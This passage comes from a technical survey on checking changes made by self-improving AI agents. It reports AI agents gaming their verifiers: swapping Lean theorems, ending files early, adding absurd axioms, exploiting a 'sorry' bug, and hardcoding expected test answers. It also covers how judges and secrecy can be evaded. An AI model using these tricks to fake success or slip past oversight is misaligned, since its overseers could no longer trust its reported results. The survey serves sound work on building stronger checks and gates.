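Lean has similar loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a model trained to write Lean proofs, lists several ways to get a false pass. The model can replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, so that Lean checks a proof of the wrong statement. It can insert a command that ends the file early, so that Lean never reads the real theorem. It can also add an absurd axiom and derive the theorem from it. An evaluator can catch these tricks by comparing the proved statement with the original and listing every axiom the proof uses.

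Software bugs can also let an incomplete proof pass. A Lean proof may contain the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, which normally triggers a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that suppressed this warning in certain cases, so a command that searches for proof steps could report success on a theorem that had not passed the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another model that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) treats the case as an example of reward hacking and argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

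Three proofs are not many, and the kernel's logic wasn't at fault. The evaluation had relied on Lean finishing without reporting an error, which is weaker evidence than the kernel's approval of the theorem. Users can also weaken the kernel's guarantee themselves. The Lean command native_decide lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so anyone who accepts the proof has to trust the whole compiler. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, known compiler bugs have made it possible to prove a contradiction this way. The Lean community has since released a stricter evaluator, comparator, which permits only a conservative set of axioms and rejects native_decide.

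### Agents that change themselves around a fixed checker

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a Lean agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and way of working. The agent cannot change Lean or the scoring code. The system ignores the agent's claims of success and instead places each submitted proof under the original theorem and checks it again. It also rejects placeholders and any command that could bring in a different theorem.

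The best agent that Li and colleagues evaluated solved 45.1% of 244 competition problems that the search had not used, compared with 12.7% for the starting agent. In that run, the practice problems became harder as the agents improved. In a second run with a fixed set of practice problems, the best agent solved 32.0%. This comparison somewhat favours the first run, because they reported the best result from each run but evaluated agents from many generations of the first and only two agents from the second. Both scores are far below the 99.2% of Goedel-Architect, a system whose workflow people designed.

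Lean checked only whether each proof was correct. The system chose parent agents based on how many practice problems they had solved, so it selected changes by a measured score, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the starting agent, although every proof that counted towards its score had passed Lean. A proof checker prevents an agent from faking success on a task, but it doesn't prove that a change to the agent will help with the next task.

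*SEVerA* (Singh, 2026) uses proof for part of the decision about the agent itself. A language model writes the agent's program, which must satisfy a formal specification on all inputs, and the agent's usefulness is measured separately. For the airline, the specification could require that a refund never exceeds the price paid, and measured results could then be used to choose between the candidates that comply. Singh reports that the specifications also led to better agents by eliminating bad candidates during the search. This split seems more practical than proving that a change is an improvement overall, because a designer can state a rule about refund amounts precisely without having to define good service.

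### Why no gate can be both sound and complete

These systems all let some bad changes through or turn some good ones away, and a designer might hope that a cleverer gate would do neither. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no fully automatic gate can guarantee this for all programs. It uses two definitions:

- A gate is sound if every change it accepts is a real improvement.
- A gate is complete if it accepts every real improvement.

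The gate must also finish with a verdict every time. The proof needs only a simple measure of true value, in which a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

Suppose that someone had written a sound and complete gate. Take an incumbent that outputs 0, so its score is 0, and write a candidate that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and this very candidate.
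2. If the gate accepts the candidate, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects the candidate, output 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. So no such gate can exist. The candidate needs a copy of its own code to give to the gate. This is the only delicate step, and a standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can always obtain such a copy.

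Besides the odd scoring rule, the argument works for any score that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as one program can score higher than another. An agent's expected success in an environment is one such score.

This first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which states that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have a given property that concerns what they compute, unless all programs have it or none do. Once the incumbent is fixed, being better than the incumbent is such a property. The researchers acknowledge that, for a simple gate, their theorem nearly restates Rice's. Their proof also uses the gate's own verdict to build a specific candidate that defeats the gate, which is a clear case of verifier gaming.

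The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't predict how often a real gate will be wrong. A gate could correctly judge every change its proposer ever submits and still fail on a program nobody will write. Either guarantee is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The theorem also covers only gates that compute their verdicts, not gates that consult a person. Human review could therefore help, but the theorem is no evidence that people would judge the difficult cases correctly.

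### Search, chance and secrecy

The second theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* also rules out a weaker requirement than a verdict on every candidate. For programs in general, no gate can be guaranteed to find an improvement among the proposals whenever there is one, even if it can read the proposer's code. The counterexample is a proposer whose first proposal is a program that runs the gate's search procedure and checks the result. The program outputs 0 if the procedure chose it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the incumbent.

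If the procedure picks the first proposal, it has picked a program no better than the incumbent. If it picks anything else or reports that there is no improvement, it has missed the only improvement on the list. The procedure doesn't have to classify every program, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover this case directly, and this result therefore adds more than the first.

Random decisions don't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any given candidate. If it always finishes, it can use only a limited number of tosses for that candidate. An ordinary program could then run through every sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

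Repeated runs can make a randomized gate more consistent, but they don't change which answers it tends to accept. Lu proves this for majority votes over independent runs if the gate accepts each answer either at least two-thirds of the time or at most one-third of the time. If a gate accepts a wrong answer 75% of the time, a majority of three runs accepts it 84% of the time.

Hiding the gate's code from the proposer helps in practice, but it can't restore a guarantee that covers all candidates, because the candidate that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it. A proposer that can't see the code can't build that candidate by the method above. It can still learn to predict the gate's verdicts from earlier ones, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* points out that this makes secrecy less effective over time. The theorem still applies when one agent proposes changes and another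 reviews them, since a single program could simulate both.

### What a proof-only gate misses

A gate that accepts a change only with a valid proof avoids the first theorem by giving up completeness. If its axioms are true and its checker works, it accepts only improvements. But it misses infinitely many real improvements.

A program could list every pair of incumbent and candidate that a proof-only gate will ever accept, by working through all possible proofs in order of length. But no program can list all the true improvements under the scoring rule above. A change counts as an improvement only if the incumbent scores 0, and some incumbents score 0 because they run forever. No program can list all the programs that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add those to its list by hand and get the complete list, so the gate must miss infinitely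 many.

The argument depends on incumbents that never stop. If the incumbent visibly outputs 0, every better candidate has a simple proof, which is a record of it outputting 1. This reason for missing improvements therefore disappears for agents that always answer within a time limit. Improvements can still be missed when the goals are richer. A rule such as "never pays the same refund twice" covers infinitely many possible sequences of requests, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber accepts this limit for his machine, arguing that people couldn't do much about an improvement without a proof either. That is true if they also insist on proof, but a designer willing to rely on tests can still use such an improvement.

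A proof may also exist but be too long to use. Lu works out when a short certificate can replace checking every possible challenge. The checker must never approve a false claim, and every true claim must have a certificate of manageable length. Both conditions can hold for restricted problems. For example, suppose two circuits only combine 100 yes-or-no inputs with XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1). Testing whether they always give the same output could mean trying 2^100 different inputs, but comparing which inputs each circuit uses takes about 100 steps. If a method met both conditions for every claim of the form "this proposal withstands all challenges", two classes of computing problem that most experts believe to be different would be equal. Designers should therefore expect short proofs only for restricted kinds of change.

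### How time limits restore the guarantee

The impossibility results depend on allowing programs to run for any length of time. Real gates limit how long an evaluation runs and how many proposals they consider. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that under these limits, a simple procedure is both sound and complete in the search sense, meaning that it never picks a change that isn't an improvement and finds an improvement whenever the proposals contain one. The procedure runs the incumbent and then each proposal for at most a set number of steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the incumbent. It skips any proposal that takes too long to generate.

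The earlier trap, a candidate that does the opposite of what the gate decides, no longer works. Such a candidate has to run the gate inside itself, but the gate runs several programs up to the time limit, which takes longer than any one candidate is allowed. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

The same approach extends to agents that interact with an environment, if the environment's probabilities are known and the number of steps and possible observations is limited. The gate can then calculate the exact expected score by working through every possible course of events. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10^20 courses of events, so the calculation can be impractical even when it is possible in principle.

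Checking every case works well when there are few of them. Lu gives the example of a function that looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value for any position outside the list. The specification covers eight positions, from −3 to 4. A faulty repair that checks only for positions that are too high passes four sample tests, but at −1 it returns the last item instead of the default. Running all eight cases exposes the fault, and passing all eight amounts to a proof because the specification covers nothing else.

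However, the guarantee applies only to the score within the time limit. If an agent gives a correct answer one second too late, the gate counts it as a failure, so the procedure is sound and complete for a measure that differs from the true value.

### A score that rises while the agent gets worse

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how far the two measures can diverge over several rounds. Suppose there are six tasks, and the true score is the number the agent eventually gets right. The gate counts only those it gets right within the time limit. The first version solves all six, but too slowly. Each new version solves one more task in time, but gives a wrong answer on another that the previous version solved too slowly.

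| Version | Right and on time | Right but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three changes because each one raises the measured score. That score rises from 0 to 3 over the three rounds, while the true score falls from 6 to 3. The same pattern can continue for any number of rounds if there are twice as many tasks as rounds.

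The loss in this example comes entirely from late answers that the gate doesn't count. There is no noise, no margin that allows small losses, and no deliberate attempt to fool the gate. Whether the true score falls depends on what the designers want. If a late answer is worthless, as it would be for an agent that steers a car, the measured score is the right one and the agent has improved.

The researchers built this example by hand, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not how often it happens. It also suggests a precaution that needs fairly little extra computation: repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer time limit. With enough time, the starting version scores 6 and the next one scores 5, so the first loss becomes visible. The designers can then return to the old version if they have kept it. The researchers leave open how fast the true score could fall if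 the proposer learned when these longer evaluations happen.

### What better search can't reach

A sound check also limits what a higher score can mean. Lu studied agents that repair small programs built as trees of AND, OR and XOR operations. The agent may change operations only at permitted points, and an exact checker compares each repaired program with the target on every possible input. A program with eight inputs has seven operations, so an agent allowed to change all of them can build 3^7, or 2,187, different programs.

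One agent tried these programs in a fixed order and needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. Another used each failure to rule out other candidates and needed about 10, not counting its own work in ruling them out. The second agent was more efficient, but both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. A benchmark that allowed each agent only 50 calls would show a large gain, which could be mistaken for a wider range of abilities.

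When Lu allowed changes only to the four operations next to the inputs, just 81 tasks remained within reach. A smaller case with four inputs shows why no search method can get around such a restriction. Suppose that the target is

(a AND b) OR (c AND d)

and the agent may not change the top operation, which is AND. Set a and b to 1, and c and d to 0. The target gives 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into 0, so the right half of any program that the agent can build gives 0, and the AND at the top then gives 0 as well. To solve this task, someone has to give the agent permission to change the top operation.

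Lu's general theorem, which Lu describes as elementary, extends this to other systems. If a new version relies only on evidence that the old rules allowed, and the old check would have accepted that evidence for the same tasks, then the new version can't solve any task that no possible agent could solve under the old rules. A designer who claims that a loop has gained a new ability, and not just better search, therefore has to show which permission or check has changed. Wider permissions can also make an agent less efficient. With eight inputs, they raised the fixed-order agent's average from 41 calls to 1,094.

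Lean has checked the argument about the top operation for trees of every size. It has also checked formal versions of the three main theorems in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Lu's paper lists what Lean has and hasn't verified, and the general result on majority votes is among the parts still open. This list is useful because a project that compiles in Lean can easily give the impression that every claim in the accompanying paper has a formal proof.

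### When the goal is missing

A gate can only be sound relative to a goal, and it can't determine a goal that nobody has given it. Lu proves a simple version of this. Suppose management has decided whether the airline pays for cancelled flights in cash or in vouchers, but nothing in the system records the decision. No response satisfies both policies, so a gate that must be sound under either one has to reject every response. More computing power, a stronger model or a longer proof wouldn't change this.

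Stating the policy once solves the problem, and the gate can then apply it without further help. If only the managers know the policy, they have to state it at some point, but they don't have to review each decision. Otherwise, it could come from another authorised source, such as a contract that specifies how the airline must pay.

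## Dividing the decision between fixed checks, a language model and people

Once the airline's managers have stated their refund policy, a program can check whether a refund followed it. It can't check whether the agent explained the decision clearly, or whether a new prompt line states a general rule rather than repeating the answers to a few test cases. A person or a language model has to read the text to judge that, and in a loop that runs for hundreds of rounds, it is usually a language model.

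In Wahi's example from contract review, the proposer adds a rule that limits the length of a contract. If the limit comes from a professional standard, it will also be right for contracts outside the test set. If the proposer guessed it because three failing cases exceeded that length, it may be wrong for the next contract. The two rules can have the same wording, so a program that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Wahi leaves that distinction to a language model, although the model also needs some evidence of where the limit came from.

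### Four roles in a fixed order

Wahi keeps the language model as a judge but lets fixed checks overrule it. His system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four agents.

| Role | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Explains why training cases failed | Suggest new prompt text |
| Optimizer | Drafts a small edit based on that explanation | Run tests or apply the edit |
| Teacher | Grades the text of the edit | Rewrite or apply the edit |
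| Orchestrator | Runs all checks and tests, and applies or undoes edits | Apply an edit that a fixed check or the Teacher has rejected |

The first three have no tools, know only what the Orchestrator tells them and start afresh each round. If the refund agent used this system, one round would go as follows:

1. The Critic reads the failed training cases and reports that conversations run out of time before the refund goes through.
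2. The Optimizer drafts a line telling the agent to issue refunds sooner.
3. The Orchestrator runs four fixed checks. They reject a draft that adds more than one example, normally allow changes to at most two instructions, and reject text that tells the agent to read files or run commands. The edited prompt must also still parse and ask for the same output format.
4. The Teacher grades whether the new line is general, concise, consistent with the rest of the prompt and possible to carry out.
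5. The Orchestrator applies the edit and reruns the training cases. It keeps the edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

After a rejection or a fall in the pass rate, the Optimizer gets the reasons and can try again, up to three times for each kind of failure. If it still fails, the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

The Teacher can block an edit, but it can't overrule a fixed check or accept an edit that lowers the pass rate. This reduces the harm from a lenient judge. In the earlier example, a judge that accepted 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones let through 80 good and 180 bad changes per 1,000 proposals. If a test with the same error rates must also approve each change, and its mistakes are independent of the judge's, 64 good and 36 bad changes remain. The share of accepted changes that are good rises from 31% to 64%, but the test rejects 16 good changes that the judge accepted.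 The improvement is smaller if the judge and the test tend to make the same mistakes.

The division of roles offers less protection against the Orchestrator. Wahi describes it as an agent too, and it both runs the fixed checks and applies the edits, so both steps depend on it following its instructions. The Teacher also looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case, which a program would probably do better.

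### What the gates stopped

In about 50 rounds across ten test suites, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals by the fixed gates.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring guide | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary case, which no honest agent should pass | 1 |

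The first row contains the six harmful edits mentioned earlier. The Teacher had approved all six, and only the rerun in step 5 caught them. If the Teacher approved about one edit per round, roughly one in eight of the edits it approved was harmful.

Small differences in a prompt can have large effects. In one of Wahi's suites, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to use tools he had removed. Adding an instruction not to use them fixed two of the cases. Nearly the same instruction, placed above the older one and stating that it took priority, fixed all four. A judge could easily have given both versions the same grade.

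Some of the 13 events are weaker evidence for the fixed checks. Two were rejections for too many examples, but the Optimizer may have been following its instructions, which allowed three examples per edit while the check allowed only one. The placeholder shouldn't be counted, since it is the one the automatic gate had accepted.

The count also can't show how many bad edits passed every gate or how many good ones were rejected. Wahi leaves the comparison with another loop, and the question of how much his agents improved, to a separate paper.

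The order of the gates also saves money. In the round on Wahi's largest suite, described earlier, running the tests used about 3,000 times as many tokens as diagnosing, drafting and grading together. The fixed text checks cost almost nothing. Even if the Teacher had used all 15,000 of the tokens used outside the tests, it would break even by stopping one bad draft in 3,000 before the tests, provided it rarely stopped good ones. No gate rejected anything in that round, which he says is usual.

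He also admits that the text check for forbidden tool use catches only the phrases on its list, and that the Teacher reads text written to win its approval. He proposes splitting the judge into four roles. One model would list the facts without giving a score, a second would argue for a high score, a third would argue for a low one, and a fourth would decide. A confirmed memory leak would cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5. Similar caps didn't help when Wahi put them in a single judge's prompt, but here a separate model would look for the leak first. He hasn't tested this design, and he warns that debate between models can make a verdict more confident without making it more accurate.

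### Improving the judge along with the agent

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, take nearly the opposite approach and let the loop improve its judge. In their earlier post, they argue that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve, because the search loses its direction once all good candidates score about the same. In one of their experiments, the reviewer stayed fixed throughout a search and by the end accepted all 75 of the paper-writing agent's papers, so it could no longer tell better papers from worse ones.

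The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps an archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each version in it contains judges as well as the agents that do the work. An editing agent can change the code of both. Each judge stays frozen between checkpoints, and a newer one replaces it only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor. The comparison uses a pessimistic estimate of each judge's performance, and the old judge stays if there is a tie.

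After replacing a judge, the system deletes every score that the old judge gave. This matters because in a control run that kept the old scores, a new judge hardly changed the ranking of the agents. The system then has to score old work again, so it limits the extra work by allowing replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a search with 1,024 evaluations, rescoring everything at each of these points would add at most 1,023 more. If a replacement could follow every evaluation, rescoring could add over 500,000.

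The anchors come from outside the loop. For reviewing papers, they are real accept-or-reject decisions, and for grading mathematical proofs, they are marks given by people. For DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, they are patches that had passed or failed the official tests. If each judge's estimated score on the anchor is within η of its exact score, the system guarantees that a replacement based only on the anchor is at most 2η worse on it than the old judge. This guarantee doesn't cover work that differs from the anchor examples.

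The coding agents still had to pass tests, so their results are the easiest to trust. On 28 DeepSWE tasks that the search hadn't used, the Red Queen Gödel Machine's best agent passed 23, compared with 21 for an agent from a search without a learned reviewer. On 166 Polyglot tasks, the numbers were 119 and 116. Both differences are small, and each comes from one search per method.

It isn't clear that the reviewer's verdicts caused the difference on DeepSWE. That search used seven reviewers after the starting one. The first six accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so they gave the search almost no useful information. The last accepted only 21% of the failing patches but also only 35% of the passing ones. Its strength, by the formula given earlier, was about 0.13, barely above a useless judge's 0. The system had also found its best coding agent before this last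 reviewer took over. Working on both jobs may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared. The two-task difference could also be due to chance.

### Does the anchor solve the problem?

The original objection was that repeated selection finds a judge's errors. The anchor can reveal errors on familiar examples, but the agents keep producing new kinds of work for which nobody has the right answers. In paper writing, Iacob and colleagues' comparison therefore relied entirely on learned judges. One judge was their own system's reviewer. The other three accepted 42% of the papers by one of the system's writers and 26% of those by the fixed-evaluator writer. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from the system's reviewer, but no person read the papers.

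The proof-writing results show the problem more clearly. Three automated graders gave the system's best proof writer an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system with a human-designed workflow. One of the graders had developed alongside the proof writer. Without that grader's scores, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08, so the proof writer no longer has an advantage.

That grader gave full marks to 12 of the writer's 20 proofs, while the others gave full marks to 8 and 9. For the human-designed system, each of the three gave full marks to 11 proofs. The newer grader may have recognised good proofs that the others missed, since it agreed best with human marks on existing proofs. Or the writer may have learned to produce proofs that this grader overrates. Human graders would have to mark the new proofs to settle this.

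In Iacob and colleagues' tests, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search judged 88% of a held-out set of human papers correctly, the best result of any reviewer they tested, but it accepted machine-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, their system also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the system's writers, and its accuracy on human papers was 80%.

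The equal rates show that the reviewer became stricter with machine-written papers, but not that its verdicts were right, because nobody had established how many of those papers deserved acceptance. If they were worse than the human-written ones, a fair reviewer should accept fewer of them.

The anchor prevents one serious failure, in which judges and agents change together until high scores no longer mean anything. In their post, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that it also ties the judge to whatever the labelled examples can measure, and that their results come from short searches. Their design is closer to Wahi's than it first appears, because the system can't change its scoring code or its anchor, so fixed data determine which judge it uses. But where no test exists, the chosen judge still decides which agent is better.

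A loop can also make its evaluation harder without a learned judge. In another experiment by Iacob and colleagues, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. One group of searches added larger obstacles over time, while the other kept the original task. The researchers then asked the resulting agents to train robots to jump, a task not used in the searches. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without them. Five searches per group are too few to say how much the harder tasks helped, but designers could try making tasks progressively harder wherever a program can measure success.

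### Using a judge to look for cheating

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave language-model judges the narrower job of spotting agents that game their tests. They put 154 difficult programming-contest problems into folders where an agent could read and edit the visible tests and the program that ran them. They hid up to ten more tests for each problem. The judges saw the problem and the agent's final code, and people then reviewed the work that the judges or other automatic checks had flagged.

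For nine problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. On those nine, a judge based on GPT-5 missed two known cases of cheating and wrongly flagged two honest solutions. On the rest, it missed no known cheating and wrongly flagged one honest solution. Over all 308 submissions, this corresponds to a verifier strength of about 0.8. However, only 12 submissions contained confirmed cheating, and the reviewers checked only a few of the unflagged submissions, so the judge may have missed more.

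The hidden tests added little to the search for cheating. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these involved cheating, three contained shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some agents also copied a few expected answers into their code and still failed the visible tests, so a search limited to submissions that passed those tests would have missed them.

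A gate usually needs to reject a faulty program even if the agent was honest, so the hidden tests are more useful for a gate than for finding cheats. The judge was useful for both. Its warnings led people to find three partial solutions by Claude Code that had passed all visible and hidden tests, so a gate that used only the tests would have accepted them.

This success is consistent with the failures of Wahi's judges, because deciding whether code contains a list of expected answers is much easier than grading its quality. The experiment also didn't reward agents for getting past the judge. An agent selected over many rounds for avoiding the judge's warnings might learn to hide the same shortcuts better.

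Gabor and colleagues also expect the task to be harder in large software projects, where other researchers have found judges much less reliable. They report that METR's judge missed 16.7% of cheating by GPT-5 on longer tasks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR had found 18 cases of cheating in 789 runs. At those rates, the judge would flag about 50 runs, 15 of them correctly. A person who read only the flagged runs would read about 50 instead of 789, but would miss three cases of cheating. Automatically rejecting every flagged run would discard about 35 honest ones.

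Anthropic also uses both kinds of check. According to Gabor and colleagues, its published reports on the Claude 4 and 4.5 models describe hidden tests and automatic classifiers that look for cheating on coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 triggered the classifier in 14% of cases and failed hidden tests in 5%, while both figures were 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gabor and colleagues note that Anthropic gives few details about the classifiers and no figures on their accuracy. The reports cover tests of finished models, not how Anthropic decides which changes to accept when its models help with research.

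### When a change can run without a person

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* gives a rule for deciding when an automatic gate may act alone. Wang and Qi developed it for a platform at the company Uniphore that studies its agents' past work, proposes changes and puts approved ones into use. A change may go live without human approval only if

- the platform has kept the old version, so that it can restore it without another verdict from the gate
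- someone has measured the strength of the check, and it meets a required minimum.

The table shows how the rule applies to different changes.

| | Old version kept | Old version gone |
|---|---|---|
| Check measured and strong enough | Runs unattended, such as edits to prompts, tools and skills | A person must approve |
| Check weak or unmeasured | A person must approve, as with changes to weights on this platform | A person must approve |

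For the refund agent, the platform would keep the old prompt and measure how often its judge agreed with a check of the booking database. If the agreement was high enough, a new prompt line could go live automatically. If nobody had measured the agreement, the platform would refuse to decide and would record what was missing. A rejection, by contrast, would mean that the check found the new version worse.

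Wang and Qi argue that a strong check and easy recovery can't replace each other. A strong check still makes mistakes, and without the old version those mistakes may be permanent. Easy recovery doesn't help much if a weak check keeps approving bad changes, because the agent then switches from one poor version to another. A stored copy is also useful only if someone notices the damage, and the check that approved a change may not be able to detect it.

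The second condition may be stricter than some loops need. In one of the Atari comparisons described earlier, agents with unreliable tests still kept most of their progress when they could undo changes. But those agents were only playing practice games, and a company whose agent already serves customers has more reason to be careful about what goes live.

### What an undo restores

Wang and Qi tested recovery with an agent from the airline part of the τ²-bench benchmark. An unchanged agent's results can vary between runs, so they first ran it twice and found the same outcome on 95% of 20 tasks. After they changed the prompt and restored the stored copy, agreement with the original was again 95%. This is expected, since the restored prompt was identical, but it gives a baseline for other kinds of undo.

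They then hid the old prompt and asked a language model three times to write an edit that would restore the old behaviour. On the 30 training tasks, the resulting agents' outcomes matched the original agent's 75%, 83% and 90% of the time, compared with 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent. Together, the three attempts fell 16 percentage points short, more than chance would plausibly explain. The gate rejected all three, so a platform that had lost the old prompt would have been left with the bad change.

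The three attempts used similar wording, so they test only one way of rewriting an undo. Their pass rates were 52% to 57%, compared with 62% for the original. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment shows that the agent behaved differently but not that it had become worse.

Even perfectly undoing a change to an agent can't reverse what the agent has already done. Wang and Qi applied three approved prompt changes, one at a time, and compared the outcomes on 50 tasks with the original agent's. On average, 25% of the outcomes differed, compared with 8% when they reran the original agent, so the prompt changes altered about 17% of outcomes beyond ordinary variation.

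The pass rate hardly showed this. Over the three changes, 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success. A gate that compared only the totals would have detected almost no difference, although many customers would have received a different result. If the same share applied to a real airline, an agent that handled 1,000 requests before the change was undone would treat about 170 of them differently. Restoring the prompt wouldn't recover a refund already paid to the wrong person.

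### What the measurement and the approval require

The rule sets no minimum strength for a check. Wang and Qi recommend basing the minimum on how much harm a bad change would do and measuring it separately for each platform. In their experiment, the strength at which choices started to get worse varied between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on how many runs the gate averaged.

Their separate limit on false accepts can require many labelled tasks. Suppose the airline wants to be 95% sure that its judge accepts no more than 5% of failed work. A judge with a false-accept rate of exactly 5% would correctly reject n different failed tasks with probability

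0.95^n

This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the judge has to reject 59 different failed tasks without a mistake. Repeated runs of the same task don't count as separate evidence, because a judge often makes the same error each time. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, and the agent fails only some of them, so it couldn't provide enough evidence even for a perfect judge.

By these standards, Wahi's Teacher should not approve changes alone, since nobody has measured its strength. His loop keeps the old prompt and reruns the tests, but the tests also need checking, since one of his suites had wrong labels. The last DeepSWE reviewer in the Red Queen Gödel Machine has a measured strength of 0.13, which is far too low for it to decide alone.

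People do much of their work before a change reaches the gate. Contract reviewers wrote the labels for most of Wahi's suites, and people's decisions on papers and marks on proofs served as anchors for the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Errors in those labels can affect every later decision, so checking them may be a better use of time than reading each proposed edit.

Wang and Qi's platform still requires a person to approve changes to weights. The platform keeps the old weights, but a learned judge evaluates the changes, and such judges had failed there without warning. The person approving a change also has to rely on test results. Wang and Qi tested the rule only with prompt edits, and it is still unknown whether human approval would catch bad weight changes that a judge misses.
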